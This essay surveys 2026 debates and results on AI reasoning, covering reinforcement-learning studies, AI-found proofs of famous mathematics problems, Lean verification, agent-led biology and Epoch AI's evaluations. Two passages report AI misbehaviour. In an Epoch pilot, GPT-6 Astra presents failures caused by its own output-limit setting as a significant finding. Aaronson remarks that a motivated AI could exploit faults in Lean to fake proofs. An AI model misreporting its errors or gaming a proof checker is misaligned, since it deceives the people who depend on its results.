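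Reinforcement learning can also teach models to combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the answer is 3 × 7 + 5. After training, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen.

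Some researchers remain sceptical. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training improved models' answers without changing how they represented arithmetic errors internally. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that models stay close to what they learned first, so they improve mainly on problems they already handle well. Training on hard problems extends the range of problems a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. This would explain why ProRL found gains on unfamiliar tasks while Yue and colleagues found losses in mathematics and programming, which the original models already knew well.

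The findings no longer conflict as sharply as they did in 2025. Ordinary training on familiar material mainly turns rare successes into reliable ones. It can add abilities when a task is just out of reach and the model already has the component skills. But most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and much longer training might produce results that researchers can't predict from this evidence.

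Even if Yue and colleagues were right about every model, the limit they describe is what the text-trained model can do, which is not necessarily the limit of what people can do. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts may be one that nobody has written down. With a checker, a system can pick it out from the 255 failures, learn from it and produce it reliably. So on tasks with a checker, a system could surpass every person whose writing the model read, even if the text-trained model already had the ability.

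### Is human data a limit or a foundation?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. He wrote that this helps for a while, but then search and learning, two general methods that can use more computation, overtake those programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

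In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, applied a similar argument to training data in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that developers are running out of good human data, and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already understand. They said machines should instead learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and might then find better ways of reasoning than humans use. Their main example was AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

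Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from people. Sutton now says that they represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that early training can limit a system later. They trained a network to recognise images from a collection in which some classes were much more common than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. The range of images it could get right within several attempts eventually shrank. This did not happen to a network that started from random settings and learned only from rewards. But an image classifier has only a few answers to choose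 from, so even random guesses earn some rewards.

Random text hardly ever earns a reward, and Yue and colleagues think this is why language models need to start from human writing. A Go program chooses from at most 362 moves, whereas a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and nearly all sequences of tokens are nonsense. But Go also has far more possible games than any computer could examine, so the number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation. A more important difference is that one side wins every game of Go, so even two random players produce a win to learn from, while a machine typing at random could continue for the lifetime of the universe without producing a proof worth rewarding.

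Zhang, Neubig and Yue measured how much early exposure to a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its skill to that subject. They changed the subject of their arithmetic problems, for example from animals in zoos to teachers in schools, but kept the underlying mathematics the same. When the new subject made up none or only 0.1% of the model's early training, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the early examples of the new subject had only two. This supports the view that text supplies concepts that trial and error can build on. It also suggests that the amount of text needed may be small. In this experiment, a program rather than a person had written the problems.

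Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that human science also depends on shared writing, so a machine that needs human text to start is not obviously more dependent on it than a person is.

Silver is now trying to do without human examples. The startup he leads, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games, and was valued at $5 billion in September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer because it rejects large language models. Investors' confidence is not evidence that the approach will work. Sutton himself holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a machine could not master it by simulated practice alone, the way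 AlphaGo Zero mastered Go.

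## AI results in logic and mathematics

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski could not answer the question, but in 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that they were enough after searching for about eight days. EQP followed hand-written rules and did not learn from human proofs. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though people first had to translate the problems into formal language.

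In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months. By August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems, and nobody could say the same of those solutions. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes a "complicated mix of feelings" about one of the ten problems, which Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

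### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous matter and apply Newton's second law to it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction, which smooths out motion) and f is the outside force. The first two terms on the right are the acceleration of the moving fluid. The question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where speeds grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

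OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the answer is yes. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner. The vortex speeds up, but its energy stays finite because it also shrinks. Anyone can choose a flow and use the equation to calculate the force it needs. It is hard to find a flow where the terms on the right of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force f stays smooth.

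OpenAI used agents, copies of a model that can run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. The work went as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI's staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can develop a singularity with no outside force.
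3. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

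The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 98 billion words, about as many as 300 people hear and read by the age of 30. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and passed ideas between groups, but the agents found the proof.

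Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for about a year. Scientific American reports that they used an approach from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and relied on language models to explore the possibilities. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields Medal winner, explains that the solution is built in layers. A broad, slow motion amplifies a small, fast ripple until the ripple takes over, and the process then repeats on a smaller scale.

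Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, according to Live Science. OpenAI says that the rumours turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before its release. It accepts that they came first on the forced Euler problem and says that the two proofs differ significantly. Its announcement conceded that anonymised data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, but said this was unlikely. It later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months.

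The origin of that idea is disputed, but the next result had a clearer human source. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a Navier–Stokes fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than OpenAI's result. They used AI heavily but followed a route that experts had expected to work, as Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first finds an approximate solution that keeps repeating its shape on smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Buckmaster and Alpöge also wrote a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu.

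### Unique Games and other results

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

A unique game is a set of unknowns linked by constraints. For example, each unknown might be a digit, and each constraint might fix the difference between two of them, counting round from 9 to 0. If all the constraints can hold at once, finding a solution is easy. One digit determines every digit linked to it, so ten guesses are enough. But if even a few constraints conflict with the rest, this method can fail badly. The unique games conjecture is that, with enough possible values for each unknown, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints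 can hold at once from games in which hardly any can.

Many other results depended on the conjecture. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information so that a few random checks reveal errors. Experts had usually tried two other codes, and Moshkovitz called this one "some alien craziness". The proof is the clearest case in 2026 of a method that people had not been pursuing, although Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof exists. Human experts were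 also making progress, and three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of the proof spread in September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

The October release also included a proof that L = BPL, which means that tossing coins doesn't let a program with very little memory solve any additional problems. Aaronson says that this was never in serious doubt, so the achievement was proving it. Other results were more surprising. A question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007 turned out to have the opposite answer from the one most experts expected, and a faster way to multiply large matrices used a completely different approach from earlier methods.

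Later results vary in how much they owe to earlier work:

- **Yang–Mills theory.** On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. Five outside experts accepted the proof but complained, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on.
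- **Permanents and determinants.** The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to calculate, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that permanents are not. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The two proofs give different lower limits on the number of steps, with Anthropic's the higher.
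- **Lattice cryptography.** A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some new encryption systems rely on the difficulty of finding short distances within one. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that it credits to an internal Claude model. One gives a new attack by quantum computer on certain highly structured lattices, and three support the security of other systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the US standards but expected it to improve.

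### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that there are about as many primes up to n as there would be if each number x had that chance of being prime, independently of the others. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is 1,000,000.

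In the summer of 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that it made unexpected progress on a related question. Drawing on decades of human research, it raised the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. By October AI had proved that none of them is further than 3/8 from the line. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof made with Claude, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

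Alpöge describes the method in the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, so if each root repeats three times, at most four of them are different. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that had each solution as a repeated root, because the more often each root repeats, the fewer different roots are possible.

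Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude had found some new ideas in a simplified setting, and Alpöge chose the full problem that most resembled it. Their substitute for repeated roots was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge thought this one step would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line".

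Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The method also draws on existing mathematics, including Stepanov's argument and, on Tao's first reading, the full power of several modern branches of number theory. But mathematicians had known Stepanov's argument for over fifty years without managing to extend it to whole numbers. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with a related result from OpenAI's October release and ends 41 days later, so some of the groundwork also came from AI.

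### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one has to write the numbers as 2m and 2n and name the law that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). Lean rejects the proof if any step lacks such a justification.

A checker can still mislead people about what a proof achieves. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on four checks:

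1. **The statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. **The code runs.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** A file could use the name of Riemann's function for a much simpler one and prove something trivial. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
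4. **The proof doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.** Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth check matters because past faults in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such faults. But he noted in November that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

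Checking a proof in Lean verifies only its formal version. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but the written argument could contain mistakes.

AI can also help people find errors in human proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

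### Why AI succeeded early in mathematics

These results support the prediction that machines would surpass people early at abstract reasoning. Moravec predicted superhuman reasoning programs around 2031, while the forecasting site Metaculus still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Yudkowsky points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of very advanced AI. This makes it harder to dismiss the success as luck, as one could if AI companies were announcing whichever famous problems happened to suit their systems.

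At least three other explanations compete with the idea that evolution left people poorly equipped for logic. One is that the AI systems learned from human mathematics. The Riemann proof would have been impossible without it, and even the strange code in the Unique Games proof answers a question that people had posed and studied. But every mathematician has access to the same literature, so this explains how the systems caught up with leading mathematicians better than how they surpassed them.

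Massive parallel search may also explain the Navier–Stokes result. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours could do up to 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years of full-time work for one person, and no team of people could organise that much effort in four days. The result is therefore a poor test of whether a machine reasons better than a person, step for step. The October results are better evidence, because most of them needed only one agent. But a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve, and a single agent can still write far more than a person could.

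Easy checking is harder to separate from Moravec's explanation, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. According to OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes, the agents found the proof before it was translated into Lean, so the checker does not seem to have guided that search. Checking may still have mattered earlier, if training on problems with checkable answers taught the model to reason. If so, the same systems should do much worse at reasoning that a program cannot check.

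The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence for the evolutionary argument, that human reasoning has the most room for improvement in long deductions, only if the proof has to be long. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously, and has admitted that the announcement's claim of a 250,000-page written version was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the true figure is about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. If the proof shrinks to a few hundred pages, then people failed to find it for 167 years because they missed an idea, not because they have difficulty with long deductions.

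### Solving and understanding

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), explains how a proof can be logical without being intelligible, or the reverse. A machine can check a logical proof step by step. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible as well, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first grasping the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's result an answer, not yet a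 solution. They also accept that understanding without rigour causes trouble, since an inspiring but incomplete proof can discourage others from working on a problem.

Tao had described a practical version of this worry a few days before the announcement. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so whether the equations can break down matters little for weather forecasts. In his view, the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it, and an AI solution from which they learned little could spoil it as a source of further advances.

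One reply is that a new construction is itself an idea, even if nobody has explained it well. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help, partly because it was badly written. But when Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what a key part of the proof achieved, the model pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. Moshkovitz concluded that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". People can eventually extract ideas from an unreadable paper, as they have learned new openings from Go programs.

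The medallists' objection is also mainly about what mathematics is for. It doesn't show that people still reason better than machines, because a proof that no person can follow may be beyond people for the reason Moravec gave. Unreadable proofs would count against the machines' ability if they were unreadable because they contained no general ideas, only an enormous number of special cases. The step from repeated roots to theta lifts suggests that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does contain general ideas, but mathematicians had barely begun to study the other proofs.

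### Choosing problems and building theories

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts that make them answerable. There is much less evidence from 2026 about whether AI can do this. Clay chose the Millennium problems, Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and OpenAI's staff decided when to switch from Euler to Navier–Stokes. In the summer, Claude made progress on a different question from the one it was given, but that question was also well known. This doesn't prove that machines are bad at choosing problems. Their developers mostly gave them problems that people already cared about, because solving those is the most convincing way to show what a system can do.

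There are early signs of theory building. On 7 December Alpöge announced proofs of many major problems in number theory, and wrote that the key was finding "the right definition", after which "everything was ready". Number theorists had long felt that such a concept must exist. A good definition can matter more than any single theorem, because it turns many separate problems into cases of one. If a machine found this one, it would be the strongest evidence so far that AI can do more in mathematics than answer other people's questions. But Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, could find no statement of the definition the next day, so outsiders could not judge how much of it came from Alpöge or the machine, or whether mathematicians would find it useful.

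## AI results in scientific research

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that AI researchers too readily expect success at chess to carry over to law, medicine and science, where nobody can write down all the rules. A chess program can learn from millions of games with definite results, but there is no immediate way to tell which of a million machine-written legal arguments are good. A machine also can't quickly become superhuman at medicine if the medical knowledge it would need doesn't exist yet. Both problems hold people back too, so in Narayanan's view the limits on reasoning have "nothing to do with biology".

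At least for mathematics, the proofs of 2026 contradict the essay's description of superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. The essay also calls reasoning that could replace human experts in scientific research "still very much unsolved". That claim is harder to judge, because research includes both checkable and open-ended tasks.

### Prediction tools

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of the chain with a median error of 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of an atom. The next best entry's error was 2.8 angstroms. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis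 and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

In weather forecasting, DeepMind's hurricane model, described in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. Experts who can consult many models make the official forecasts, so the model did better than an organised group of people at predicting storm paths, though only over part of one season.

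A program can't work out exactly what a protein or a hurricane will do, as it can with a chess move, but both fields provide plenty of definite answers. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over decades, and forecasters find out within days whether a hurricane forecast was right. A machine can therefore do without complete rules if it has enough feedback, so a lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle than a lack of complete rules.

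But these tools do little to support Moravec, because they find patterns in large amounts of data, which is arguably closer to perception than to abstract reasoning. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape but doesn't explain why it folds that way.

### An enzyme system found by agents

Deciding which of a billion groups of proteins deserves a closer look is a more open-ended task. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search:

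1. Anthropic's team gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a single brief. It was to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins.
2. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks.
3. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them.
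4. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they had filed 19 reports for people to read.

One agent made the discovery on a tangent, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it worked out how many copies there were and checked whether they matched any known system or appeared in published papers. The whole search used about 216 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes.

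The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a previously known enzyme, a partner gene, and between 3 and 21 evenly spaced copies of a stretch of DNA. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that uses stored short sequences to guide an enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats in ART produce short RNA molecules, but they don't know what these molecules do, and they haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active.

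Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they were part of a defence against viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012.

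It is also unclear how much of the finding was new. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people's knowledge and direction played a larger part than Anthropic suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote up the work are senior molecular biologists.

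If Claude found the pattern without help from Mestre's work, agents took less than a day to notice something that specialists had also thought worth studying. That would be good evidence of judgement, even if Mestre was first. The finding would be much weaker evidence if his drafts or Anthropic's biologists guided the search. Outsiders can't yet compare the two pieces of work because Mestre's is unpublished. Either way, one promising report out of 19 doesn't show how well the agents chose overall.

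### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI research is easier to measure than biology because agents can run most of the experiments on a computer. In 2025 OpenAI illustrated GPT-5's usefulness to scientists with hand-picked cases, and warned that expert oversight was still essential. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead gives success rates for the work that its own researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main figures:

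| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

Agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks, which is more than they would have if they made errors at a constant rate. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would fall to about 21%. This suggests that agents can do some kinds of task at almost any length and fail at others even when they are short.

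Success varies a great deal by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. How easily the work can be checked can't fully explain this difference, because one can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, whereas someone watching a training run has to judge whether an odd-looking graph matters.

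Agents have contributed less to deciding what to do. Earlier OpenAI data showed that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement, and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

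### The same work to a professional standard

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement.

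In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who saw so many blank answers would probably have checked the settings first. It is easy to deduce that even a capable model can't answer if it runs out of space, but Astra apparently overlooked this possibility. Wason's students made a similar mistake when they looked for the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tested only examples that fitted their first guess.

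In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or cheaper models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, another weakness they share with people, as Trouche's experiment with disguised arguments showed.

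GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Yet the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, which consists largely of tasks that a program can score. This supports Narayanan's warning about generalising from such tasks. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models can already do makes them look less capable than they are.

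### Research with and without a score

Two studies from August 2026, both about research on AI safety, come close to directly testing Narayanan's explanation. Only one gave the AI systems something to measure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team could measure each behaviour, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

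*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals without carrying out either. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance, but it probably did worse than a person. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

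The same models that can devise a better method than an expert may therefore be unable to tell which of two untested plans is better. Trial and error can make up for poor judgement when each trial is cheap, but a researcher with funding for only one of ten projects can't rely on it.

The comparison is imperfect because it measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. A model that disagreed with them could occasionally be spotting something they had missed, but testing this would require carrying out the rejected proposals as well. The people in TASTE also disagreed with the experts nearly a quarter of the time, so human judgement is far from ideal here too.

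### From prediction to theory

A machine can predict something accurately without having a theory of it. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with planets, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions of where each planet would go next were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to state the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law of gravity says that the force is

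F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula they recovered from the model was nothing like this, and it changed from one group of solar systems to another.

The model could make its predictions without Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler found in 1609 that planets move in ellipses, and anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its later ones without a concept of force. Newton's law is more useful because it also applies to falling apples and tides.

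In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that what a transformer learns about orbits depends on how it is trained. They had the model predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its training data. Given a long record of past positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they gave it only the last few positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and instead developed an internal representation of the force. A transformer can therefore find something like Newton's law, but in this case people who already knew the law had chosen restrictions that steered the model towards it.

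The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a much harder test, proposed by Hassabis, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The test suits this question well because Einstein needed no new experiment, so a lack of laboratories could not explain a system's failure. By 1911 he had proposed that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century further than Newton's theory allows.

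One part of the answer would be easy to check. General relativity predicts that an orbit turns by an extra angle on each circuit:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²))

M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

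But a theory can pass this check and still be wrong. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. In 1915, before anyone had properly tested the other predictions of Einstein's theory, preferring it required recognizing that it explained the orbit without adjusting a constant to fit. The check also did not measure partial progress during the years Einstein spent on versions that failed.

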